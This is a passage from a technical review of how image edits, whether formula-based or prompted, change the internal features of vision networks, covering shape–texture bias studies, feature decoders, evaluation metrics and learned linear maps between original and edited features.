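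The two changes affect mostly different parts of the picture. The hue shift turns the sky violet and the tail-light yellow but barely changes the car, because grey has no hue to rotate. The prompted edit should change only the car. Both would change a red car, but the hue shift would turn it yellow. The hue shift would turn a car blue only if it started out cyan.

If a unit's activity rises after the prompted edit and the rest of the picture stayed the same, the change to the car caused the rise. The hue shift cannot show this on a red car, because it changes the car and its surroundings together. On a grey car, it changes mainly the surroundings. This makes it a useful comparison, since a unit that responds strongly is probably following the background.

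The prompted edit, however, doesn't show which aspect of the paint matters. Going from grey to bright blue changes the hue and greatly increases the saturation, so the unit might simply respond to vivid colour of any hue. A hue shift on a red car is a better test of hue because it keeps the saturation fixed. Perceived brightness can still change, since yellow looks much brighter than red at the same HSV value, but one can calculate the difference and allow for it.

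Only the hue shift can show how features vary around the whole colour circle. Sun rendered shapes in closely spaced hues and found that the features of trained networks trace a loop. Components that complete one or two cycles per turn of the colour circle account for 84% to 88% of the variation, and the loops for different shapes lie in nearly the same planes. An untrained network showed this regular structure even more clearly, scoring 0.976 against 0.868 for a trained one, so a regular response to hue is not evidence that the network learned about colour in training. Prompted edits would give uneven steps around the circle, because "bright blue" specifies a final colour, and a white car and a red car need different changes to reach it.

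Neither the hue shift nor the prompted edit can show on its own whether a feature responds to blue cars or to any blue surface. That would also require painting something else blue, such as a garage door. Both changes can cause responses to something other than colour. The hue shift may activate features that respond to unusual scenes, since few photographs have a violet sky, and the prompted edit may leave traces of the editor that features respond to.

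A compromise is to outline the painted panels and set the hue and saturation inside the outline by formula. This gives an exact change to a chosen part, but a person or a model has to draw the outline for every photograph. The car's reflection in a wet road also stays grey, because it falls outside the outline.

### Style transfer and the dispute over texture

Style transfer lies between a pixel formula and a prompted edit. To make the cat with elephant skin and their other conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. For each chosen pair, a computer adjusted a picture step by step until it matched the layout of the object photograph and the surface statistics of the texture photograph. As with a classical transformation, a formula can express this goal. But the formula measures layout and surface with a trained network's features, so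 what counts as "shape" or "texture" depends on that network.

The resulting 1,280 images each combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, drawn from a set of 16. Among answers that matched either category, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its rate of shape choices to 81%, so the preference for texture was not built into the architecture.

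These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that convolutional networks choosing among all their classes named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures also gets the same preference score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

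Burgert and colleagues, who replied to the texture claim by removing one cue at a time, used only classical operations. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted shape by shuffling square pieces of the picture, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. After a 6 by 6 shuffle, the ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy and people kept 76% of theirs. The ResNet-50 kept 83% after a 3 by 3 shuffle, which leaves larger pieces intact, and 92% in greyscale.

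This separates which cue a network follows when two cues conflict from how much its accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on each, two questions that the conflict images had merged. A network may follow texture in a conflict and still do well when texture is weak. How much a network relies on each cue also depends on its training data. In the same tests, networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

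The comparison has a weakness because the operations differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The shuffle's greater strength may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise the doses. Using hand-designed features, they measured how far apart the 16 categories lie relative to the spread within each category, a ratio *J*. The damage done by an operation is then

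1 − *J*(changed images) / *J*(original images)

They compared Gaussian blur, which weakens texture, with a smooth distortion that bends shapes. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy to the blur, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture. But the blur also weakened shape information. At one representative setting, it reduced a measure of edge structure to 57% of its original level, while the distortion left both texture measures above 80%. Some of the accuracy lost to the blur may therefore have come from weaker outlines.

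Kim and colleagues instead showed shape and texture in separate, cleaner images. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these, or almost none, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The original claim of a strong general texture bias now looks doubtful, but the evidence does not establish a general shape bias either. The measured bias depends on the operation and its strength, even when every operation has a known formula. Prompted edits make this problem harder. If features change more when an editor removes a car's mirrors than when it reddens the rims, the first edit may simply have changed more of the picture.

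### When a classical transformation is the better probe

A classical transformation is the better choice when a formula can change the property under study, as it can for orientation, position, size, overall colour and fine detail. It is also better when the amount of change matters, because a researcher can turn an image in equal steps of 10 degrees, whereas an instruction to make a car "slightly bluer" doesn't specify an amount.

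Simple transformations such as rotations and colour shifts are also the right place to start with a new measuring method. If a measure can't detect a rotation, or a learned map can't predict one, poor results on prompted edits may be due more to the method than to the network. These transformations are also quick to apply. A computer can shift the hue of every photograph in Stanford Cars in minutes.

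The choice of transformation still needs some care. Many networks are trained on mirrored pictures, so invariance to horizontal flips may reflect only how the training data was prepared. An upside-down car, by contrast, is so unlike the training pictures that the network's response may have little to do with how it handles ordinary cars.

No simple formula exists for lighting a car's headlights, removing its mirrors or opening a bird's beak, so a prompted edit is usually the practical option. A classical edit that makes a related change can still help check whether a unit is responding to traces of the editor. If the unit responds both when an editor paints the car blue and when a formula recolours the same panels, such traces are unlikely to explain the response.

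## Measuring what an edit changes in the features

The steps for measuring an edit's effect on a layer are the same whether a formula or a written instruction produced the edit. A researcher runs the original and edited images through the backbone, matches locations between the two feature maps, marks where the picture changed, and compares the feature vectors there. The main example below is a photograph of a parked car in which an editor has turned the rims red.

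### From two images to a displacement

Both images have to be resized, cropped and colour-scaled identically, because any difference in preparation would also change the features. Krey and colleagues used images 288 pixels wide for ConvNeXt and 384 pixels wide for SwinV2. The last stage therefore has a 9 by 9 grid in ConvNeXt and a 12 by 12 grid in SwinV2, so the same rim tends to cover more locations in SwinV2.

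For most prompted edits, the researcher can compare the features at each location before and after the edit, because the car stays in place. After a rotation or mirror flip, Krey and colleagues moved every feature vector to its new position before comparing, since the comparison would otherwise pair a wheel with a piece of sky. An editor may also shift the picture slightly. A four-pixel shift is half the width of a location at ConvNeXt's second stage but an eighth at the last, so it distorts the comparison more in early layers.

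To mark the edited region, Krey and colleagues resized and blurred the two images, measured the colour distance between them at each pixel, and kept the pixels where it exceeded 50. For example, the distance between a grey of (120, 125, 130) and a red of (190, 30, 35) is √(70² + 95² + 95²), or about 151. A location on the feature grid belongs to the region if any pixel in its square does.

This method can miss some side effects and include others. Brightening every pixel by 20 levels gives a distance of only 35, so the mask leaves out a faint change across the whole picture. The mask would include a repainted shop sign behind the car, and the sign's effect on the features would count as an effect of red rims. Outlining the rims by hand keeps out changes like the sign. Comparing the features outside the region with those of a no-change control helps detect the faint changes.

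The similarity within a region *R* is then the median of the cosine similarities at its locations:

*S*(*R*) = median of cos(*a*(*h*, *w*), *b*(*h*, *w*)) over the locations (*h*, *w*) in *R*

where *a* and *b* are the two feature vectors at row *h* and column *w*. Krey and colleagues used this measure to compare real features with ones based on a learned map's predictions, but it works equally well for an edit pair.

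Restricting the measure to the region matters a lot for small edits. Suppose each of two visible rims touches four locations on ConvNeXt's 9 by 9 grid. The table uses invented similarities to compare the red rims with a faint change that affects the whole picture equally.

| | Red rims | Faint change everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 8 locations on the rims | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Each of the 73 other locations | 0.98 | 0.93 |
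| Average over all 81 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Median over all 81 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Median over the rims | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The average over the whole image is the same for both, although the rims' features changed drastically in one case and slightly in the other. The median over the whole image is even worse, since it would stay at 0.98 however much the eight locations changed. The median inside the region has a milder version of this problem, because the mask includes locations that the rim barely overlaps. If these make up more than half of the region, the median mostly reflects them.

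Cosine similarity also leaves out information that the displacement keeps. The displacement is the edited image's features minus the original's:

*Δ*(*h*, *w*) = *b*(*h*, *w*) − *a*(*h*, *w*)

Suppose one edit moves a feature vector from (100, 0) to (100, 10) and another moves it from (100, 0) to (100, −10). Both results have a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the original, even though the displacements, (0, 10) and (0, −10), point in opposite directions. An edit that only doubles a vector's length leaves the cosine similarity at 1, even though the displacement is as long as the original vector.

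The displacement's length measures how far the features moved. Typical vector lengths differ between layers, so this length should be divided by the original vector's length before layers are compared. The displacement's direction becomes informative when compared with the directions of other displacements. If giving different cars red rims moves their features in similar directions, the cosine similarity between their displacements will be high. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, but real features vary much more in some directions than in others, so higher similarities can arise by chance. Displacements from unrelated edits to the same cars give a fairer baseline.

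Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, used a similar measurement to rank concepts for FaceNet, a face-recognition network that gives similar faces nearby output vectors. They used a generative model to change a portrait's hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age or smile, taking the new value from another portrait. They then averaged how far each kind of change moved FaceNet's output vector. Changes of gender and glasses moved it furthest, and they suggested that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who put on glasses. The ranking may partly reflect the size of each edit, because a change of gender alters much more of the face than a change of smile. The distances also include any changes that the generative model made just by encoding and decoding the portrait.

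### What a change or its absence shows

| Similarity on the rims after the edit | Similarity there in the no-change control | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The layer responds to something in the edit |
| Low | Equally low | The editor alone could explain the change |
| High | High | The measure detected no response |

Even in the first case, the layer may be responding to a change other than hue, such as higher saturation or spokes that the editor redrew.

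The third case counts against the layer encoding rim colour only if the edit succeeded and the measure was sensitive enough to detect a response. If the two feature maps were exactly equal, no later step that used only this layer could tell the images apart. In practice the maps nearly always differ a little, and a small difference can carry a lot of information. Suppose the feature vectors have length 50, and red rims shift them by 0.5 at right angles. The cosine similarity is then 0.99995, which looks like no change. But if the shift has the same direction for every car, and cars otherwise vary by only about 0.1 in that direction, a linear probe could recognise red rims almost perfectly.

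To test the measure's sensitivity, one can recolour the rims by formula in increasing steps and find the smallest change it detects. Earlier layers provide another check. If the features change strongly at ConvNeXt's second stage but barely at its last, the edit must have worked, and the later layers have probably reduced the difference. A probe at the last stage can then show whether any usable information about rim colour remains.

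### Turning features back into images

A displacement at ConvNeXt's last stage has 1,024 numbers per location. Researchers cannot tell from its length or direction what changed visually, so they use feature decoders, which are generative models that turn a feature map back into an image. Many different images can have nearly the same features, and decoding methods differ mainly in how they select one.

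The most direct method searches for an image whose features match. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines the set of solutions as

*π*(*h*) = argmin over *x* of *L*(*f*(*x*), *h*)

where *h* holds the target features, *f* is the network, and *L* measures the mismatch, for example as a squared distance. If the search adjusts pixels freely, the result tends to look unnatural. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, kept it closer to real photographs by using an existing diffusion model. At each denoising step, their method computes the features of the predicted clean image and steers the next step to bring them closer to the target. This needs no training, but a single image takes about two and a half hours.

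A second approach trains a network to produce the image in one pass. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) is an early example. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained such a decoder on 115,000 photographs to minimise the squared pixel error. With this loss, the best guess for a detail that the features don't determine is an average of the possibilities, which usually looks blurred. The blur can be useful because it shows where information is missing. Allakhverdov and colleagues used reconstruction quality to compare how much information different backbones keep. But they warn that features unlike those in the training data can produce implausible images, and an edit may well create such features. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) adds that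 the decoder has to be powerful enough, since otherwise the image may lack details that the features contain.

A third approach generates many images from the same features. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained a diffusion model to generate images from a single feature vector for the whole picture, then sampled repeatedly from the same vector. Whatever stays the same across the samples is probably in the features, and whatever varies greatly probably isn't. For the red rims, this would mean decoding the edited features with ten seeds and checking whether the rims are red in all ten images.

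Krey and colleagues used FeatInv, a method that Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (*FeatInv*, 2025) designed to keep the spatial layout. It builds on MiniSD, a small diffusion model that produces images of 256 by 256 pixels. FeatInv first enlarges the feature map by interpolation to a 32 by 32 grid, and a small convolutional network converts it to the format that MiniSD uses internally. In a design called a ControlNet, trainable copies of parts of MiniSD then process the result and add their output to that of the original parts, whose weights stay fixed. The added connections start at zero, so the model begins with MiniSD's ordinary behaviour and gradually learns to use the features during training. The text prompt is the same for every image and describes only a high-quality, detailed and professional picture.

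The decoder is trained to predict noise, as usual, on ImageNet photographs paired with their features. Each backbone and layer needs its own decoder. The decoded image should look natural and have the same features as the original, but it need not match the original pixel by pixel. To test this, Neukirch and colleagues decoded the last feature maps of 10,000 photographs and ran the decoded images through the same backbone again. In the table, "pooled" means the decoder received only the average of all the feature vectors.

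| Backbone | Median cosine similarity | Original top class among the new top five | Cosine similarity, pooled | Top-five match, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 87% | 0.09 | 47% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% | 0.18 | 42% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% | 0.14 | 47% |

Keeping the spatial layout clearly helps. The match with the original features, which Neukirch and colleagues call very good, has a cosine similarity of 0.61, or an angle of about 52 degrees, so the decoding error could easily be larger than the change in features from a small edit.

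The class results are also weaker evidence than they appear. When Neukirch and colleagues gave MiniSD only the name of a class and a broader category, ConvNeXt put the right class among its top five for 92% of the generated images. An image can therefore pass this test by showing a typical member of the class, without reproducing anything specific to the photograph. The cosine similarity at each location is a more demanding test.

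To see what a change in the features does, Neukirch and colleagues decode the original and altered features with the same random seed and compare the images. They repeat this for five seeds and take the median difference at each pixel. Fixing the seed removes one source of variation, and the median reduces the influence of an unusual result. It's a good procedure for edit pairs too, although the decoder can still exaggerate or suppress a small difference in the features.

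### Detail that comes from the decoder

The features from a car's front may contain enough information to show that the headlights are on, but not the shape of the bulbs. A diffusion model will draw plausible bulbs anyway. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) gives an example with low-resolution pictures. Replacing intact buildings with damaged ones can leave the low-resolution version almost unchanged, so no decoder could tell from it whether the original buildings were intact or damaged. Removing the buildings does change it, and any decoder consistent with the input has to show something similar there. A decoded image may likewise be reliable about a large change but not about its details. According to *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026), decoders have to supply more of the picture as the features become more abstract, so the last layers are the riskiest to interpret.

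Shirahama and colleagues measured how far the features of a convincing image can be from the target features. They took ResNet-50 features from 200 photographs and decoded them into images with their own method and with the diffusion decoder of Bordes and colleagues. The average squared distance between the target features and those of the decoded image was 8.6 for their own method and 277 for the diffusion decoder. The average for the most similar real photograph in the same large collection was 70.7, so a different photograph matched the target features better, on average, than the diffusion decoder's image did.

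Bordes and colleagues had reported that their decoder was faithful. For DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3, the original photograph was nearly always the closest of 50,000 photographs to the decoded image in feature space. Both results can be true, because the original can be closer than every other photograph and still be far from the decoded image. The distance matters more than the rank for measuring a small displacement.

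A close match in features doesn't guarantee a realistic picture. Some of Shirahama and colleagues' images had nearly the right features but were unrealistic, such as one of a wolf with broken anatomy. In their ResNet-50 test, people rated 17.1% of the images as unrecognisable.

Research on reconstructing what people saw from their brain activity has the same problem. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) found that methods using generative AI produced realistic pictures but generalised poorly. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) attributes the realism mainly to the diffusion model's knowledge of natural images and to sorting the recordings into familiar categories. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review, reports that researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result. It uses a control with no real signal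 to estimate how much of the output depends on the data. A similar control for red rims would replace the feature vectors at the rim locations with vectors from elsewhere in the picture, then decode the result. If the decoder still produces neat wheels, their appearance is weak evidence of what the features encode.

### Scoring the decoded image

Krey and colleagues used FeatInv to decode the features that their learned maps predicted. They then compared the decoded image with the edited photograph, using two standard measures among others. The first, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares the features of the two images in a separate network, here AlexNet:

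LPIPS(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*(*l*) · ‖*f̂*(*l*, *x*) − *f̂*(*l*, *y*)‖²

The sum runs over several layers *l*, *f̂* stands for normalised features, and *w*(*l*) is the weight of each layer. Lower values mean that the images look more alike. The second measure, SSIM (structural similarity), uses simple statistics of the pixels:

SSIM(*x*, *y*) = [(2*μ*(*x*)*μ*(*y*) + *C*₁) · (2*σ*(*x*, *y*) + *C*₂)] / [(*μ*(*x*)² + *μ*(*y*)² + *C*₁) · (*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*) + *C*₂)]

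Here *μ* is average brightness, *σ*² is the variance of the brightness, *σ*(*x*, *y*) is the covariance between the two images, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

Neither measure is well suited to a small change of colour. If a flat door panel has a brightness of 100 in one image and 120 in the other, its SSIM is about 0.98, even if one panel is grey and the other blue. Both measures also cover the whole image. Two rims 40 pixels across fill about 3% of an image 288 pixels wide, so a decoded image with grey rims and a sharp background can score better than one with red rims and a blurred background.

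Krey and colleagues therefore also had Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model that screened the original edits, judge whether each decoded image showed the requested change. Its instructions were much more lenient this time. For the bedroom photographs, the instructions were to accept any compact blob on the bed that a viewer could reasonably take for an added object, "maybe a teddy bear". Any shade of blue on a car's panels counts as blue paint, and a side mirror counts as removed if it is noticeably faded. If the original already had the property, the decoded image passes if it still has it.

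The rules are lenient because, in earlier trials, the judge had rejected correct images for being blurry and had sometimes described a property as present and then answered no. But a success under these rules means only that something suitable appeared in roughly the right place. The instructions also name the requested change, which may make the judge more likely to report it. Running the judge on decoded, unedited originals would show how often it reports a teddy bear on an empty bed.

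The judge's answers agree only weakly with the numerical measures. Krey and colleagues calculated Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores better than a randomly chosen failure minus the probability that it scores worse. A delta of 0 means no association, and 1 means perfect separation. They calculated it separately for each combination of backbone, layer, type of map and type of edit, and reported the median. The percentages in the table follow from the deltas if there are no ties.

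| Measure | Photographs | Median Cliff's delta | Success scores better than failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional cosine similarity | Bedrooms | 0.221 | 61% |
| Regional cosine similarity | Cars | 0.131 | 57% |
| LPIPS | Bedrooms | 0.081 | 54% |
| LPIPS | Cars | 0.072 | 54% |

Guessing would give 50%. Regional similarity did better than LPIPS, and successes had the higher regional similarity in about three quarters of the combinations. Still, the association is too weak for either measure to show whether a particular image contains the change. It's also unclear whether error in the measures or in the judge contributes more to this weakness. Krey and colleagues say it was not feasible to have people check every image, but even a few hundred human ratings would help answer this.

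### Random perturbations and sparse features

A decoded image might show red rims because the features moved in a suitable direction, or because the decoder turns almost any shift into an acceptable picture. To test the second possibility, Krey and colleagues measured how far a learned map moved the features, then moved the original features the same distance in a random direction. They also tried half and twice the distance, and decoded everything with FeatInv.

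For ConvNeXt, the learned shifts gave better images than random shifts of half, equal or double the length. For SwinV2 and DINOv3, random shifts of half the length did as well as the learned shifts or slightly better, while those of equal or double length did worse. The direction therefore matters, at least for larger shifts. But a random direction is a weak baseline, because it probably leads to combinations of features that no photograph produces. A harder comparison would use the shift from a different edit, such as lit headlights, scaled to the same length. Krey and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the map's contribution to the good results from the decoder's.

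Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use decoding to interpret single units of a sparse autoencoder. They change one unit's activity, leave the others alone, and decode the result. If the unit has activity *z* at a location and contributes *z* times a fixed vector *w* to the features *h* there, multiplying its activity by *γ* gives

*h*′ = *h* + (*γ* − 1) · *z* · *w*

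At *γ* = 1 nothing changes. Adding only this difference to the original features avoids introducing the autoencoder's other reconstruction errors. In one example, the photographs that most strongly activated a unit all showed birds with pale tails, but the birds also had similar poses, and some were in flight. Increasing the unit's activity turned the tail feathers white in the decoded image, which suggested that the unit encodes colour.

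To test whether the decoded images help, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal model, which of two new photographs would activate a unit more. On North American birds with DINOv3 features, it was right 73.0% of the time when given examples of high and low activity, and 74.8% when also given the decoded images. Adding them raised accuracy in seven of eight such comparisons, though only by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and lowered it slightly on ImageNet with DINOv3.

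Gu and colleagues also checked whether their interventions changed the monitored unit's activity in the intended direction. The interventions did so 64.4% of the time for units that describe single image patches and 87.0% of the time for units that describe the whole image. A convincing change in the decoded picture is therefore not enough to establish what a patch unit encodes. Researchers can check red rims the same way, by running the decoded images for the original and edited features through the backbone again and comparing the difference between the resulting features with the displacement that the decoder was supposed to show.

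## Predicting the effect of an edit with a learned map

A displacement describes what an edit did to the features of one photograph. If the edit has a regular effect, a researcher could learn a rule from some edit pairs and use it to predict the edited features of an unedited photograph. Lenc and Vedaldi showed that a linear correction largely undoes flips and rotations. Krey and colleagues later tested how simple such a rule can be. They asked whether a similar correction works for prompted edits, which follow no formula, whether one rule works at every location of a feature map, and whether transformers behave like convolutional networks.

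### Datasets, backbones and maps

The photographs came from Stanford Cars, CUB-200-2011 (11,788 pictures of 200 kinds of bird) and the bedroom part of LSUN, whose pictures vary more in viewpoint, lighting and clutter. Besides the five car edits, Krey and colleagues used three for birds (blue plumage, an open beak and a preening pose) and four for bedrooms (a teddy bear on the bed, an unmade bed, blue bedding and lit lamps). They took features from the last three stages of ConvNeXt and SwinV2, and from the sixth, ninth and final blocks of DINOv3.

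For each edit, backbone and depth, they trained four kinds of map from original to edited features.

| Map | Input for predicting one location | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Shared linear | The vector at that location | One matrix and one offset |
| Small nonlinear | The vector at that location | One hidden layer of 512 numbers |
| Convolutional | A 5 by 5 neighbourhood | Two layers of 3 by 3 filters |
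| Transformer | The whole feature map | Four attention layers |

The shared linear map predicts the edited vector *y* at row *h* and column *w* from the original vector *x* at the same place:

*ŷ*(*h*, *w*) = *W* · *x*(*h*, *w*) + *b*

The matrix *W* and the offset *b* are the same for every location and every photograph. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss that combines two kinds of error. With the cosine term in its usual form, the loss is

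*L* = 0.3 · (mean squared error) + 0.7 · (1 − *S*)

where *S* is the median cosine similarity between predicted and true vectors over all locations of an image, averaged over a batch of images. The squared error penalises wrong lengths as well as wrong directions, and the cosine term only wrong directions.

A median over the whole image changes little when only a few rim locations change, so the map learns to make the rims red almost entirely from the squared error, which turned out to be enough. In a side test on blue paint and headlights, maps trained with different losses all produced the edit, but those trained on squared error alone lost more of the background. A Huber loss, which penalises large errors less steeply, improved LPIPS by 10 to 12% but made no visible difference.

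For rotations and mirror flips, Krey and colleagues moved each vector to its new position before applying the map, as they did when comparing features. A map that receives only one vector cannot use a wheel's features from elsewhere in the image. After the reordering, it only had to learn how those features change when the wheel is on its side. For horizontal mirroring, moving the vectors was enough, without a learned map. The transformer receives the whole feature map, so it could also perform rotations without the reordering, but the decoded cars lost much of their structure.

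### The cost of sharing less

At ConvNeXt's last stage, each vector has 1,024 numbers, so the shared map has 1,024 × 1,024 weights and 1,024 offsets, or about 1.05 million parameters. Giving each of the 81 locations its own map would raise the total to about 85 million. In the most general linear map, each of the 82,944 numbers in the output feature map would depend on all 82,944 numbers in the input, which would require about 6.9 billion weights (82,944²).

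Sharing also makes better use of the data. With 10,000 photographs, a shared map has 810,000 examples to learn from, while each of 81 separate maps has only 10,000. Wheels appear in different places in different photographs, so each separate map would have to learn about wheels independently.

Krey and colleagues tried the version with 81 separate maps. It produced the right edit in every case they show, but neighbouring locations did not fit together well, and the decoded images looked warped. The distortion was worst for edits to a particular part, such as the rims, and mild for greyscale edits.

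### Which edits the maps predicted

The results below come from decoding the predicted features into images, with the uncertainties that decoding and automatic judging bring.

| Change | Success of the predictions |
|---|---|
| Greyscale, hue shift | Good with most maps at all depths |
| Blue car body, red rims | Among the most reliable prompted edits |
| Headlights, bedroom lamps | Mostly at the later depths, inconsistent at the earliest |
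| Side mirrors removed | Dependent on the car, with some mirrors only shrinking |
| Teddy bear, police lights | Reliable mainly at the last stage of ConvNeXt and SwinV2 |
| Solid coloured squares | Difficult for maps that use one location, easier for the other two |

For part colours, the map has to confine the change to the right surface. When it predicted blue plumage on birds, it mostly left the beak and eyes unchanged. The predicted teddy bear usually had the right position and colour but the wrong shape, although the transformer got its proportions right more often. DINOv3 was less consistent. Some of its predictions looked plausible, but others were too dark or changed the colour of other objects. Its results were worst at the middle depth.

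Krey and colleagues conclude that the shared linear map often does nearly as well as the larger ones, and increasingly so deeper in the network. Their LPIPS scores for ConvNeXt on the bedroom photographs support this but also raise a question about the comparison. The table averages the scores over the four groups of changes: photometric, geometric, masks and prompted edits. Lower scores are better, and only values in the same column are comparable, because each stage has its own feature decoder.

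| Map | Second stage | Third stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared linear | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Small nonlinear | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Convolutional | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Transformer | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Krey and colleagues describe the transformer as the best map at every depth, but at the last stage the linear map has the lowest error here. A more capable model should not do worse unless something limits it. One possible cause is the hidden width of the three larger maps, which stays at 512 while the feature vectors grow from 256 numbers at the second stage to 1,024 at the last. The hidden width is therefore twice the vector's size at the second stage but only half its size at the last. At the last stage, the small nonlinear map has about 1.05 million parameters, almost the same number as the linear map.

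The narrow width may not explain everything, because limiting the linear map to 512 dimensions barely changes the decoded images. Training also differed between depths, since the last stages of ConvNeXt and SwinV2 used the original feature vectors, while earlier stages used normalised ones, which lose information about length. Among these particular maps, the linear one does better at the last stage, but showing that features become easier to predict linearly with depth would require the larger maps to grow along with the features.

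### How one location can be enough

The map can put a teddy bear in the middle of a bed even though it receives only one vector at a time, because each vector from the backbone's last stage contains information from a large part of the picture.

The part of an image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) points out that nothing outside this area has any influence on the unit's value. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) gives a rule for calculating its width by working backwards through the layers:

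*r*(before) = *s* · *r*(after) + (*k* − *s*)

Here *k* is the width of a layer's filter and *s* is its step size. ConvNeXt-Base has 3, 3, 27 and 3 blocks in its four stages. Each block has a filter width of 7 and a step size of 1, so it adds 6 locations to the width. Tracing back through the last three blocks increases the width from 1 to 7, 13 and then 19 locations. The grid at that stage is 9 locations wide, so every vector can depend on the entire photograph. At the second stage, the same calculation gives a width of 224 pixels, out of the photograph's 288.

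These are upper limits. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) measured how much each pixel contributes to the central location of ConvNeXt's last feature map, and found that pixels near the centre contribute most. A vector in the middle of the bed will therefore mostly describe bedding, but it can also reflect the headboard above and the edges on either side. If some weighted sum of the vector's numbers is high only in the middle of a bed, the shared map can use that sum to add a teddy bear only there.

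The same reasoning suggests why solid squares are hard. A square at fixed pixel positions does not depend on the picture's content, so the map needs the location's coordinates. Suppose the features contain the horizontal position as a single number that rises steadily from left to right. A linear map can produce an effect that also rises steadily, but not one that appears only in the middle. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found something close to this in DINOv2, the version before DINOv3. A linear decoder could recover a patch's exact position almost perfectly up to about the eighth layer but not afterwards, and the position information shrank to two dimensions by the final layers.

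### Why adding a constant fails

Researchers often describe a concept in a network as a direction in feature space. In the simplest version of this idea, painting something blue means adding the same "blue" vector to its features. Krey and colleagues tested this with a map that has only an offset:

*ŷ* = *x* + *δ*

It failed for several kinds of edit. An invented example with three features (car paint, blueness and sky) shows what goes wrong. The offset adds 1 to blueness everywhere. The matrix leaves the paint and sky values unchanged and sets the new blueness to their sum.

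| Location | Original (paint, blue, sky) | With the offset | With the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey door | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Door that is already blue | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Blue sky | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

The offset gets the grey door right but also changes the sky and makes the blue door too blue. The matrix gets all three right because the amount it adds depends on what is already there.

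Every change in the last column is along the "blue" direction, and only the amount differs. The offset's failure therefore rules out adding the same vector at every location, which was unlikely to work for repainting a single object. The edit could still add a single direction for blueness in different amounts. Testing that would require a map restricted to *x* plus a varying multiple of one fixed vector.

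The learned offset *b* also has little effect in the full linear map, where the cosine similarity between *Wx* and *Wx* + *b* is above 0.9992. The map could still add a nearly constant shift without *b*, because if all feature vectors have a large component in common, *W* can turn that component into such a shift.

Another restriction is to require an orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect the features but must preserve all lengths and angles. Krey and colleagues fitted the best orthogonal map directly from the data, but for the same edit it produced good images from some photographs and failed completely on others. Many edits discard information, which an orthogonal map cannot do. After a request for blue paint, a red car and a grey car should have similar features on their doors, but an orthogonal map keeps those features exactly as far apart as they were before the edit.

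Ridge regression did as well as the trained linear map on all the types of edit they compared. It finds the matrix from a formula instead of by gradual training:

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *γI*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

The rows of *X* and *Y* are the original and edited feature vectors, each with its average subtracted. The constant *γ*, set to 1, discourages large weights. This method uses no cosine loss or iterative training, so the success of the linear map does not depend on either.

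### Taking the matrix apart

A matrix with a million weights is hard to interpret directly. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *σ*₁₀₂₄*u*₁₀₂₄*v*₁₀₂₄ᵀ

Each piece takes the input vector's component along the direction *v*, multiplies it by the singular value *σ*, and outputs the result along the direction *u*. The directions *v* are perpendicular to one another, as are the directions *u*, and the pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. Keeping only the first *k* pieces gives a map of rank *k*, whose outputs span at most *k* dimensions.

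Krey and colleagues decoded the predictions of such truncated maps at ConvNeXt's last stage. The edit was usually visible even at the lowest ranks they tried. The later pieces mostly improved the details of the car and the background, with little visible gain beyond rank 512. Occasionally the truncated map produced a stronger edit than the full one, for example when removing mirrors or adding police lights. At low rank, greyscale appeared at all three depths, headlights only at the last two, and the other edits only at the last.

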